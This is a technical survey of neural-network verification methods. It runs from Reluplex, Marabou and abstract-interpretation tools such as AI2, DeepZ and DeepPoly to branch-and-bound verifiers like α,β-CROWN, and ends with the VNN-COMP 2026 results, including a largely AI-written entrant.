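With each network counted separately, Reluplex proved 130 of 171 queries, found violations in 36 and ran out of time on five. The proofs for property 1 took about 1.5 million splits over 41 networks, a negligible number compared with the 2³⁰⁰ patterns for even one network. The maximum depth of the search for property 1 averaged 47 splits.

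The properties in the table differ more in scope than their short descriptions suggest. Property 3 concerns an intruder between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead, with both aircraft flying fast. Property 7 allows any distance up to 60,760 feet, any angle, any heading and a wide range of speeds. Katz and colleagues attributed the timeout on property 7 to this large input region and to the particular network. Neurify, a later verifier that relies heavily on bound propagation, settled property 7 in under ten minutes, according to *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018).

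The developers had to judge whether each violation was a fault in the network or in the property. They accepted the violations of property 2 and considered the rule itself at fault, because the networks tend strongly to repeat their previous advice and so may prefer a turn even when the intruder is far away. The Neurify paper notes that two of the networks actually satisfy property 2, and that Reluplex returned false counterexamples for them because of a rounding bug. For property 8, the counterexample exposed an input on which the network disagreed with the original table, which confirmed a discrepancy already seen in simulations. The developers planned to correct it by retraining.

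Katz and colleagues also tested one of the networks for local robustness, using balls of five sizes around each of five arbitrary points. Around one point, Reluplex found a counterexample for a radius of 0.05 in 24 seconds and took 609 seconds to prove that none existed for 0.025. Around another, the network was robust at every size tested, but the proof took 6 seconds for a radius of 0.01 and about four hours for 0.1. That is more than 2,000 times as long for a ball ten times as wide, in only five dimensions. Katz and colleagues also tried to prove robustness everywhere at once by comparing two copies of a network, but succeeded only on small networks.

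The ACAS Xu queries became a standard test for later tools. They were still among the 2026 competition benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) reports that an earlier edition allowed only 116 seconds for each query.

### Reluplex against general-purpose solvers

To find out whether a special method was necessary, Katz and colleagues gave existing software eight simpler queries about two of the ACAS Xu networks, with a four-hour limit for each. For each query, the software had to determine whether a chosen output could reach a chosen value.

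| Solver | Queries solved | Seconds per solved query |
|---|---|---|
| CVC4 (SMT) | 0 | none |
| Z3 (SMT) | 0 | none |
| Yices (SMT) | 2 | 1 and 37 |
| MathSat (SMT) | 2 | 2,040 and 9,780 |
| Gurobi (optimisation) | 3 | 1 each |
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 to 93 |

The SMT solvers had no built-in support for ReLUs, so they received each neuron as an if-then-else statement. Katz and colleagues attribute the solvers' poor results to this and to their use of exact arithmetic, which is much slower than floating-point arithmetic. Gurobi was faster than Reluplex on the queries it could answer without splitting into cases, but timed out on all the others.

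In all eight queries a suitable input existed, so the test measured how quickly the programs find one, not how quickly they prove that none exists. The encoding also put Gurobi at a disadvantage. It gave each neuron an on/off variable s and included the condition a ≤ M·s, where M is a very large constant, so that a has to be 0 when s is 0. Gurobi starts by letting s take fractional values. If M is a million, s = 0.000002 already permits a = 2, so the condition barely constrains the search until the solver splits it into cases. A smaller M, taken from bounds on the neuron, constrains it far more. The failures are therefore only weak evidence against general solvers as a class, though they are good evidence against giving one a network without preparation.

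Later work by some of the same researchers supports this reading. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, began as a complete rewrite with its own simplex solver. In *Marabou 2.0*, Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024) describe an optional mode that computes bounds first and then passes the whole query to Gurobi. They added it because Gurobi and Marabou's own search tend to do well on different queries.

### From Reluplex to Marabou

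Marabou still splits on neurons only when necessary, but it no longer uses the Reluplex repair procedure by default. Repairing one neuron can break another, as in the run above, so a series of repairs may make no overall progress. The replacement, DeepSoI, adds up by how much each neuron violates its rule and tries to reduce the total to zero. DeepSoI also helps Marabou choose which neuron to split next by estimating which one affects the total most. Wu and colleagues report that DeepSoI consistently outperforms the older procedure. Marabou can also work on parts of a query in parallel, and it supports more than ten kinds of non-linear step besides the ReLU.

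*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent addition to Marabou that reuses work from earlier queries. Users often run a series of similar queries, for instance when they look for the largest ball in which a network is robust. Suppose Marabou has shown that no counterexample in a large ball can have neuron 4 active and neuron 9 inactive. The same must be true in any smaller ball around the same point, so a later query on a smaller ball can skip that combination. In a test on 1,000 pictures of digits, this let Marabou determine the radius for 185 within the time limit instead of 160, and reduced the average time from 316 to 234 seconds.

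Gains of this size help, but the number of cases can still grow just as quickly. Marabou avoids many more cases by analyzing the network as a whole. For each new case its search reaches, it computes bounds for the neurons layer by layer. If these bounds rule out a violation, it can close the case without another split.

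## Proof by over-approximation: Gehr et al. and Singh et al.

Sometimes layer-by-layer bounds are enough to prove a property without any case splits. In 2018 and 2019, a group at ETH Zurich built AI2, DeepZ and DeepPoly, three verifiers that rely on such bounds. They can handle much larger networks than Reluplex, but they can fail to prove a property that is true, and they don't produce counterexamples.

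### A simpler set that contains the outputs

Proving a property would be easy if one could compute f(X), the set of all outputs that a network f produces on the inputs in X, but for most networks the shape of this set is far too complicated. Abstract interpretation, a theory that Patrick Cousot and Radhia Cousot published in 1977 for analysing ordinary programs, replaces f(X) with an over-approximation, which is a simpler set that contains it.

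A verifier of this kind works with one family of simple shapes, such as boxes. It starts with a shape S₀ that contains X and pushes it through the network one layer at a time. For each layer f_ℓ, a fixed rule computes the next shape S_ℓ from the previous one. The rule is sound if

for all x in S_{ℓ−1}: f_ℓ(x) is in S_ℓ

If the rules for all L layers are sound, the last shape S_L contains every output the network can produce on X. Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018) proved this in *AI2* for rules that cover the common layer types in image classifiers.

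Let C be the set of outputs that the property allows. The verifier checks whether S_L lies inside C, and a positive result is a proof:

if S_L ⊆ C, then f(X) ⊆ C

If some point of S_L lies outside C, the property may still hold, because that point may be one of the extra points added by the simpler shape rather than a real output. The verifier can't distinguish these cases, so it has to answer "unknown" unless S_L lies entirely outside C, in which case every input in X violates the property. That can't happen in a local robustness query about a correctly classified picture, since the picture itself is in X and has the right label.

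Such a verifier is therefore sound but incomplete. Only a more precise family of shapes or a smaller input set can change an inconclusive answer. More time would not help, because the computation has already finished.

### Boxes on the example network

The simplest shape is a box, which stores a lower and an upper limit for each number and nothing else. In the example network, let z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ be the values before the ReLUs, and a₁ and a₂ the values after them, so that y = a₁ + a₂. Boxes give:

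1. x₁ and x₂ are between −1 and 1.
2. z₁ and z₂ are between −2 and 2.
3. a₁ and a₂ are between 0 and 2.
4. y is between 0 and 4.

Boxes fail to prove Claim A, that y ≤ 3.5, although the true maximum is 2. The ranges in the first three steps are exact, and the error comes from the final sum. The first neuron reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and the second only at (1, −1), and at each of these points the other neuron returns 0. The box doesn't record that both neurons depend on the same two inputs, so it allows both to reach 2 at once.

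### How AI2 uses zonotopes

AI2, short for "Abstract Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence", can also use zonotopes, which keep track of some of these dependencies. A zonotope describes each number as a constant plus multiples of shared variables e₁, e₂ and so on, each between −1 and 1. In the example, x₁ = e₁ and x₂ = e₂, so z₁ = e₁ + e₂ and z₂ = e₁ − e₂. If the network added z₁ and z₂, the e₂ terms would cancel and leave 2e₁, giving the correct range of −2 to 2, whereas boxes would give −4 to 4. Zonotopes handle every weighted sum exactly.

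Polyhedra, which are defined by arbitrary sets of linear inequalities, are more precise still. Gehr and colleagues compare boxes, zonotopes and polyhedra on the points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). The box around these points contains nine points with integer coordinates, the zonotope seven and the polyhedron five. The minimum of 2x₁ − x₂ over the four points is −1. The polyhedron gives this exact lower bound, while the zonotope gives −2 and the box −3. But polyhedra were too slow to be useful, taking several days even on the smallest networks in the study.

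Zonotopes lose precision at the ReLUs, which AI2 processes one neuron at a time:

1. Cut the shape into a part where the neuron's input is at least 0 and a part where it is negative.
2. Leave the first part as it is, and set the neuron's value to 0 throughout the second.
3. Enclose both parts in a single new zonotope.

The first step adds some points, because a piece of a zonotope is usually not a zonotope, and the third step can add many more. A convolutional layer applies the same small table of weights at every position in an image. It needs no new rule, because it is also a weighted sum followed by ReLUs. A max-pooling layer keeps the largest value in each small group. AI2 treats it like a ReLU with more cases, one for each value that could be the largest.

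AI2 can lose less precision in the third step by keeping the parts separate, as a union of zonotopes. Without a limit, the number of zonotopes could double at every neuron, as the number of activation patterns can. AI2 therefore keeps at most N, repeatedly merging two that lie close together until N are left. N = 1 gives the plain zonotope method, and a larger N gives more precision but takes more time.

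### What AI2 proved

Gehr and colleagues tested AI2 on networks that classify handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). The largest convolutional network had 53,000 neurons. The fully connected networks ranged from three layers of 20 neurons each to nine layers of 200.

The property was robustness to brightening. For a chosen δ, every pixel with brightness of at least 1 − δ may become brighter, up to the maximum of 1, independently of the others. All other pixels stay fixed. In one picture of an 8, with δ = 0.085, 84 pixels can change, which allows more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ pictures in 64-bit arithmetic. Robustness to brightening is still a much weaker requirement than robustness in a ball of radius δ, where all 784 pixels can change in both directions.

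Ten pictures and six values of δ, from 0.001 to 0.085, gave 60 queries for each dataset. On the convolutional networks, AI2 finished each query within 1.5 minutes for digits and within an hour for photographs. It proved every query with δ = 0.001 and at least one with δ = 0.085. On the convolutional digit network, AI2 proved 80 per cent of the queries at both δ = 0.025 and δ = 0.045 when it used zonotopes, and none when it used boxes. On the digit network with nine layers of 200 neurons, it proved 11 of the 60 queries with boxes, 43 with single zonotopes, and 45 with unions of up to 64 zonotopes.

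The comparison with Reluplex used the fully connected digit networks and a limit of one hour for each query. Up to 600 neurons, Reluplex usually finished within a few minutes, and the two tools proved roughly the same queries. The results on the two largest networks were very different:

| Network | AI2, up to 64 zonotopes | Reluplex |
|---|---|---|
| 6 layers of 200 neurons | 57 of 60 proved | 3 of 60 proved |
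| 9 layers of 200 neurons | 45 of 60 proved | 0 of 60 proved |

AI2 needed only a few minutes for each query on these networks. When Gehr and colleagues removed the time limit, Reluplex often ran for more than 24 hours on queries that AI2 had proved. But Reluplex found counterexamples for some queries on the largest network, which AI2 cannot do. AI2 left 15 queries open on that network, and its user cannot tell which are false and which are true but too hard to prove with zonotopes.

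Gehr and colleagues also used AI2 to compare three ways of training a network to resist attacks. For each of 20 pictures, they searched for the largest change, in the direction of a simple gradient attack, that AI2 could prove harmless. The average was 0.026 for the undefended network, 0.031 and 0.042 for two of the defences, and 0.209 for the third, which trains on the results of a stronger, multi-step attack. These figures are lower limits on the changes that are actually safe. A higher figure may mean that the network is more robust, but it may also be partly because AI2's shapes stay tighter on that network.

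### DeepZ: two parallel lines

AI2's procedure of cutting and merging works for any family of shapes, but it is slow and adds more points than necessary. DeepZ, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018) presented in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, replaces it with a formula made for ReLUs and zonotopes. Suppose a neuron's input z lies between l and u. The neuron needs an approximation only if l is negative and u is positive. DeepZ then encloses the graph of the ReLU between two parallel lines:

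λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ λ(z − l),  with λ = u / (u − l)

These two lines enclose the smallest area of any parallel pair that is sound here. A new shared variable e describes the position between them, so the result is again a zonotope, and DeepZ can process the next layer directly.

In the example, l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons, so λ is ½. DeepZ represents the neurons' outputs as

a₁ = ½z₁ + ½ + ½e₃
a₂ = ½z₂ + ½ + ½e₄

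Adding them and substituting z₁ = e₁ + e₂ and z₂ = e₁ − e₂ gives y = e₁ + 1 + ½e₃ + ½e₄, which lies between −1 and 3. This proves claim A, since the upper limit is below 3.5. The lower limit is loose, because a sum of two ReLUs can't be negative.

On a digit-recognition network with 610 hidden neurons, DeepZ was faster than AI2 and proved more. It proved exactly as much as Fast-Lin, another verifier based on linear bounds, and took as little as 40 per cent of the time. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, attribute the equal precision to both methods requiring the lower line to have the same slope as the upper one.

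### DeepPoly: two lines with different slopes

DeepPoly, which Singh and colleagues published in 2019, removes this restriction. It gives every neuron one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound, whose slopes may differ. For a ReLU with l < 0 < u, the upper bound is

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

This is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u), the same upper line as in DeepZ. The proof has two cases. If z is negative, the ReLU returns 0, and the right-hand side is at least 0 because z ≥ l. If z is not negative, the ReLU returns z, so the claim becomes z(u − l) ≤ u(z − l). This simplifies to −lz ≤ −lu, which holds because −l is positive and z ≤ u.

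For the lower bound, DeepPoly uses either 0 or z. Both are sound, since max(0, z) is never smaller than either. DeepPoly takes 0 if u ≤ −l and z otherwise, which makes the area between the two bounds as small as possible. This area is never larger than the area between DeepZ's parallel lines, and the two areas are equal when u = −l, as in the example.

Keeping both lower bounds would be more precise, but the number of combinations would grow too fast. A neuron in the next layer that adds up p such values would have 2^p possible lower bounds, one for each way of choosing between 0 and z.

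The linear bounds become useful through back-substitution. To find an upper limit for a weighted sum of neurons, DeepPoly replaces each neuron that has a positive weight with its upper bound and each one that has a negative weight with its lower bound. The result is a weighted sum of neurons one layer earlier. DeepPoly repeats the replacement until only the inputs are left, and then inserts their limits. For the example network:

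y = a₁ + a₂
  ≤ (½z₁ + 1) + (½z₂ + 1)
  = ½(x₁ + x₂) + ½(x₁ − x₂) + 2
  = x₁ + 2
  ≤ 3

The lower bound of 0 for each neuron gives y ≥ 0, which is better than DeepZ's −1. The gain over boxes comes from the third line, where x₂ cancels. Substituting the limits of a₁ and a₂ into the first line instead would have given 4 again.

For a classifier, DeepPoly applies the same procedure to the difference between two outputs. Singh and colleagues show why with a larger network that begins with the same two neurons. Its first output lies between 1 and 5.5 and its second between 0 and 2, so the ranges overlap and don't show which output is larger. Back-substitution on the difference proves that the first output exceeds the second by at least 1, so the network always chooses the first class.

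DeepZ and DeepPoly also account for rounding errors. They store each coefficient as a small interval and round its lower end down and its upper end up, so they cover every result that floating-point arithmetic could give. Reluplex and Fast-Lin did not account for these errors.

### Where the slack comes from

DeepPoly's upper bound of 3 proves claim A (y ≤ 3.5), but not claim B (y ≤ 2.5) or claim C (y ≤ 1.5). The answer for both B and C is therefore "unknown", although B is true and C is false.

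The excess can be traced to a single step. A ReLU can be written as ReLU(z) = ½(z + |z|), and the upper bound for l = −2 and u = 2 is ½(z + 2). The bound therefore puts 2 in place of |z|. That is the best constant for each neuron alone, since |z₁| reaches 2 at (1, 1) and |z₂| reaches 2 at (1, −1). But they never reach it together. In the whole square,

|z₁| + |z₂| = 2 · max(|x₁|, |x₂|) ≤ 2

while the two separate bounds allow for a total of 4. Half of the difference is 1, which is exactly the gap between DeepPoly's limit of 3 and the true maximum of 2.

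A better lower bound for the ReLUs would not help, because the calculation of the upper limit never uses one. What helps is to treat the two neurons together. Singh, Ganvir and colleagues (2019) do this in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, with an example that has the same first layer. From the limits on z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂, they derive the joint constraint

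2a₁ + 2a₂ − z₁ − z₂ ≤ 2

Since z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, we get y ≤ x₁ + 1 ≤ 2, which proves claim B. The bound of 2 equals the true maximum.

| Method | Range for y | Claim A (y ≤ 3.5) | Claim B (y ≤ 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0 to 4 | unknown | unknown |
| DeepZ | −1 to 3 | proved | unknown |
| DeepPoly | 0 to 3 | proved | unknown |
| DeepPoly with the joint constraint | 0 to 2 | proved | proved |
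| True range | 0 to 2 | true | true |

The slack builds up from layer to layer in a deep network. The upper line is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is −lu/(u − l), which is 1 when the input ranges from −2 to 2 and 2 when it ranges from −4 to 4. Loose limits in one layer widen the ranges in the next, so the lines there fit worse and more neurons' inputs appear able to take either sign. Singh, Ganvir and colleagues measured the effect on a digit-recognition network with nine layers of 200 neurons and ε = 0.015. The box around all possible outputs had a volume of about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ when they treated each ReLU separately, 5.1 × 10⁷ when they treated pairs jointly, and 3.0 × 10⁵ for groups of three.

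The computation needed to treat neurons jointly also grows quickly, since a group of k neurons has up to 2^k activation patterns to enclose. Salman and colleagues showed that no convex method that treats ReLUs one at a time can avoid the slack in general, and *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) extends the limit to joint treatment. The other remedy, branch and bound, splits the query into cases and bounds each one separately.

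### Results for DeepZ and DeepPoly

The DeepZ and DeepPoly experiments used full ε-balls, unlike the AI2 experiments. The next table gives the results for the largest convolutional networks in the DeepPoly paper. Percentages are shares of the correctly classified images among the first 100 in the test set, and times are averages per image.

| Pictures | Hidden neurons | ε | DeepZ | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
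| Digits | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% in 5 s | 97% in 50 s |
| Digits | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% in 7 s | 78% in 61 s |
| Digits | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% in 17 s | 43% in 88 s |
| Digits | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% in 133 s | 97% in 400 s |
| Photographs | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% in 39 s | 52% in 322 s |
| Photographs | 62,464 | 0.008 | 33% in 46 s | 40% in 331 s |

Singh and colleagues describe DeepPoly as always more precise than its competitors on their benchmarks. The second row is a small exception, and DeepZ also did slightly better on some smaller networks when ε was small. A smaller area for each neuron usually, but not always, gives tighter limits on the final output. DeepPoly also took three to ten times as long on these convolutional networks.

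DeepPoly had a clearer advantage over DeepZ on fully connected networks, where it was also faster. On digit-recognition networks with ordinary training and ε = 0.01, DeepPoly proved 69 per cent of the queries and DeepZ 46 per cent when the network had 1,810 hidden neurons. With 4,106 hidden neurons, the figures were 79 and 58 per cent. The largest difference was on a network that uses the smooth function tanh instead of ReLU, where DeepPoly proved 94 per cent of the queries at ε = 0.015 and DeepZ proved 1 per cent.

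These figures depend on ε and on how each network was trained. All the networks in the table were trained with DiffAI, which makes networks easier to verify. For a fully connected photograph network with 7,178 hidden neurons, DeepPoly proved 84 per cent at ε = 0.001. But one step of brightness in an 8-bit image file is 1/255, or about 0.004, so a ball of radius 0.001 contains no other picture that such a file could store. The proof covers infinitely many points and would matter if the network received its input in a finer format, but it gives little information about changes that a camera or an attacker could make to a stored photograph.

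### The first proofs for rotations

An ε-ball describes neither rotated nor slanted pictures well. Earlier researchers had tested simple rotations by listing all possible results, but that doesn't work when the rotation blends neighbouring pixels to make the picture smoother, because every angle then gives slightly different brightness values. Singh and colleagues gave the first robustness proof for rotations of this kind.

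The procedure that rotates a picture is a small program, so abstract interpretation applies to it too. Given a range of angles, boxes yield a lower and upper limit for every pixel of the rotated picture. DeepPoly can then check whether the network gives the right label to every picture within those limits.

The researchers tested one picture of a 3 on a digit-recognition network with 610 hidden neurons. Each pixel could first change by up to 0.001, and the picture could then be rotated by any angle from −45 to 65 degrees. A single box for the whole range failed, even when they computed it from 10,000 small ranges of angles, because it also contained many pictures that are not rotated 3s. Dividing the range into 220 parts of half a degree each also failed at first, because the pixel limits were still too loose. The proof succeeded when they divided each part into 300 smaller ones, computed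 pixel limits for each, and drew one box around the 300 results. The whole proof took about eight minutes, including five and a half for DeepPoly's 220 runs.

This proof covered one image and one small network, but the method is general. It splits a set that a single box approximates poorly into many parts, each of which a box can approximate adequately. If the property holds for every part, it holds for the whole range.

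### The same bounds on graphics processors

Back-substitution is the slow part of DeepPoly, because it has to run from every layer back to the inputs. For n layers of N neurons, the number of operations grows in proportion to n²N³. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) moved the computation to graphics processors, which can process all the neurons of a layer at the same time. The resulting tool, GPUPoly, has the same precision as DeepPoly. CROWN, which other researchers developed independently and after which α,β-CROWN is named, also has the same precision.

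GPUPoly also avoids much of DeepPoly's computation. A poster of the same title by Serre, Müller and colleagues notes that boxes are exact on ReLUs but lose precision on weighted sums, while DeepPoly is exact on weighted sums but loses precision on ReLUs. GPUPoly therefore computes the box limits first, since they take little computation. If they show that a neuron's input keeps the same sign, its ReLU needs no approximation, and GPUPoly can skip the back-substitution for that neuron. On one photograph network with 230,000 neurons, GPUPoly took a median of 4.5 milliseconds per picture, compared with 309 seconds for DeepPoly on an ordinary processor.

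The largest network that Müller and colleagues verified had 34 layers and almost a million neurons. They tested it on 1,000 pictures, of which it classified 356 correctly. At ε = 8/255, GPUPoly proved 229 of those robust, with a median time of 34.5 milliseconds. That is 64 per cent of the correctly classified pictures, but a certified accuracy of only 22.9 per cent over the whole test.

A network's training mattered more than its size. Müller and colleagues trained one design with 18 layers and 558,000 neurons in two ways. The version trained with DiffAI classified 372 of 1,000 pictures correctly, and GPUPoly proved 268 of them robust at ε = 8/255, with a median time of 17 milliseconds. The version trained on adversarial examples classified 823 correctly. GPUPoly proved 648 of those robust, but only at ε = 1/500, again less than one step of brightness, and the median time was 397 seconds.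 Training with DiffAI leaves relatively few neurons whose inputs can take both signs, and the linear bounds are inexact only for those neurons.

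## What verifiers can prove in 2026

Branch and bound computes fast linear bounds and splits a query into cases only where those bounds are too loose. The best tools of 2026 all use this method, according to Ladner and colleagues, and run it on graphics processors.

### Finishing the proof of claim B

Branch and bound goes like this:

1. Compute linear bounds for the whole query. If they prove the property, stop.
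2. Otherwise, choose a neuron whose input can take either sign. Split the query into a case where the neuron is active and a case where it is inactive.
3. Compute new bounds for each case, and close every case in which they prove the property.
4. Keep splitting the open cases until none is left or a counterexample appears.

Claim B says that y ≤ 2.5 for the example network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Linear bounds on the whole square give only y ≤ 3, so the verifier has to split. Suppose it splits on the sign of x₁ + x₂. If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, the first neuron returns 0, and the linear bound on the other neuron is enough:

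y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ ½(x₁ − x₂) + 1 ≤ 2

If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, the first neuron returns x₁ + x₂, and the bound is still too loose:

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂) + ½(x₁ − x₂) + 1 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 ≤ 3

The verifier therefore splits this case on the sign of x₁ − x₂:

if x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0: y = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2
if x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0: y = 2x₁ ≤ 2

All the cases are now closed, which proves claim B. Reluplex can reach the same three cases, but branch and bound uses a quick calculation after each split to check whether another is necessary. This matters in a large network, where closing a case with n undecided neurons can avoid up to 2ⁿ further cases. If the verifier has to fix the state of every neuron, the network is linear in each remaining case, so the verifier can decide each one exactly. Branch and bound is therefore complete for ReLU networks.

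The choice of which neuron to split makes no difference in the example, because the two neurons are mirror images. In larger networks, it strongly affects the number of cases. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) describes a rule that estimates, with little computation, the output bound after each possible split and picks the split with the best estimate. A verifier can also split the range of an input instead of a neuron, which works well for networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu.

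### How α,β-CROWN tightens its bounds

α,β-CROWN, which researchers at the University of Illinois and several other universities develop, has won VNN-COMP every year since 2021. It starts from the linear bounds of CROWN, which are the same as DeepPoly's, and improves them in several ways.

The α stands for adjustable slopes. If a neuron's input z can take either sign, then

ReLU(z) ≥ αz  for every α between 0 and 1

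DeepPoly uses only the slopes 0 and 1 in its lower bounds on ReLU, which can make the results loose. For example, the minimum of ReLU(x) − ½x for x between −1 and 1 is 0. Slope 0 gives the lower bound −½x and slope 1 gives ½x, both of which can be as low as −½. With slope ½, the two terms cancel and the bound is exactly 0.

In a whole network the best slopes depend on each other, so the verifier has to search for them. The search starts with the slopes CROWN would choose and computes the bound on the output (LeCates and Wu, 2026, *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*). It then uses the bound's gradient to improve the slopes, keeping each one between 0 and 1, and repeats. Every slope in this range gives a sound bound, so the search can stop at any point. Adjusting the slopes can also improve upper limits, because back-substitution uses the lower line of any neuron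 with a negative weight. Claim B involves no negative weights, so adjusting α can't prove it.

The β brings the conditions of a case into the bounds. Take the case in which both neurons of the example are active, so that y = 2x₁. On the whole square 2x₁ can be as low as −2, but in this case it can't be negative, because x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are both at least 0. Software for linear optimisation could take these conditions into account, but running it for every case is slow. β-CROWN subtracts a multiple of each condition instead:

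y ≥ 2x₁ − β₁(x₁ + x₂) − β₂(x₁ − x₂),  with β₁ and β₂ at least 0

The inequality holds throughout the case because both bracketed expressions are at least 0 there. With β₁ = β₂ = 1, the right-hand side is 0 on the whole square, so y ≥ 0, and 0 is the true minimum. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that the verifier adjusts α and β together by following the gradient. The computation consists of matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor can bound thousands of cases at once.

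α,β-CROWN also uses cutting planes. These are extra linear inequalities that the network always satisfies but that do not follow from the separate bounds on its neurons. One example is the joint constraint on the two ReLUs that proves claim B without any split. The verifier can derive others from cases it has already closed. Suppose these show that neuron 4 is never active while neuron 9 is inactive. If s₄ and s₉ are 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one, this fact becomes s₄ ≤ s₉, which can tighten the bounds in other cases.

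*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes the team's account of a further addition, Clip-and-Verify. It removes the parts of an open case where the bounds already rule out a violation, and tightens the bounds on hidden neurons in what is left. On queries about the stability of learned controllers, it more than halved both the problem size and the running time.

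### VNN-COMP 2026

Thirteen verifiers competed in 2026, up from seven in 2025. Each team chose one of three types of rented machine that cost the same, and ten tools ran on a machine whose graphics processor had 24 gigabytes of memory. The proposer of a benchmark sets a time limit for each query. The limits in a benchmark should total at most six hours, but two benchmarks went over.

For each benchmark, the organisers add up a tool's points and rescale the total so that the best tool gets 100. A benchmark with 12 queries therefore counts as much as safeNLP, which has 1,080, and the maximum score for the 24 benchmarks of the main track is 2,400. Tools get no bonus for speed.

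| | Tool | Score | Proved | Refuted | Total settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 |
| 5 | NNV | 1149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 1,991 |
| 6 | CORA | 1055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1,776 |
| 7 | Bright | 1000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 2,048 |
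| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 1,677 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 1,558 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 1,378 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 559 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 254 |

α,β-CROWN settled 94 per cent of the 3,373 queries in the main track. Without safeNLP, whose networks have a single hidden layer of 128 neurons, the figure is 91 per cent. It also scored the full 600 points in the extended track, which has six benchmarks. One of these consists of 50 queries about pairs of ACAS Xu networks, and α,β-CROWN settled all of them. In 2017, Katz and colleagues could compare two copies of a network only if it was small.

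The ranking of the other tools depends partly on the scoring. Bright settled more queries than NNV or CORA but ranked below both because it entered fewer benchmarks. NeuralSAT would have come third if penalties for wrong verdicts had not reduced its safeNLP score to zero.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool entered by Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, gives some idea of how much the more elaborate methods add. It runs a standard attack and then computes CROWN and α-CROWN bounds, without any splitting. It found 85 per cent as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27 per cent as many proofs. A simple attack was therefore enough to find most of the known violations, but most of the known proofs needed more than a simple bound. SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, which may account for part of the difference.

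### A verifier written by AI

An AI system wrote most of Vibecheck, which came second. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", a term for software made by telling an AI system what it should do.

Vibecheck combines bound propagation, zonotopes, optimised slopes, an optimisation solver and a branch-and-bound search on graphics processors. It had the best or joint-best score on 15 of the 24 benchmarks, and the organisers recorded no wrong verdicts for it. nnenum, an older verifier from Bak's group, won the first VNN-COMP in 2020 but came eleventh in 2026, running on a machine without a graphics processor.

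This is strong evidence that an AI system can implement and combine known verification methods almost as well as the leading specialists, but weaker evidence that it can invent new ones. Wehbe and Bak describe only the branch-and-bound solver as new, and qualify that with "maybe". It also helped that the code of α,β-CROWN is public and that many of the benchmarks date from earlier years. Even so, two people came within 3 per cent of the winner's score in only two months, which suggests that verification research may need fewer people and less time than it has in the past.

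### What "scale" means

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The next table lists α,β-CROWN's results on seven benchmarks, from the largest network to the smallest.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, photographs in 1,000 classes | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual network, photographs in 200 classes | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
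| German road signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN proved all 18 queries about VGG-16, the largest network that DLV had searched, but these queries differ enormously. Some allow changes to all 150,528 colour values of a photograph, while others allow changes to just one pixel. If only one pixel can change, the inputs of most neurons hardly move, so few neurons can change state and the verifier has little to split. A proof of that kind covers a tiny set of pictures, however large the network is.

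The drone benchmark's network has only 275 parameters and six inputs, but the queries cover whole regions of the drone's possible states, and the verifier has less than half a minute for each. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of the queries.

The program behind the Relusplitter benchmark makes a network harder to verify without changing its output for any input. It rewrites the network so that more neurons can take either sign. The benchmark includes both rewritten networks and some of the originals. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 of its queries, while SuperSimple settled 52.

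Vision transformers are image classifiers built from the same kind of layers as large language models. The two in the competition are very small, with two or three layers and three attention heads, the units that let parts of the input influence each other. They also use an easier-to-verify layer in place of one standard type. They classify about 60 per cent of small colour photographs correctly. At ε = 1/255, one step of brightness, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 queries, each within 100 seconds.

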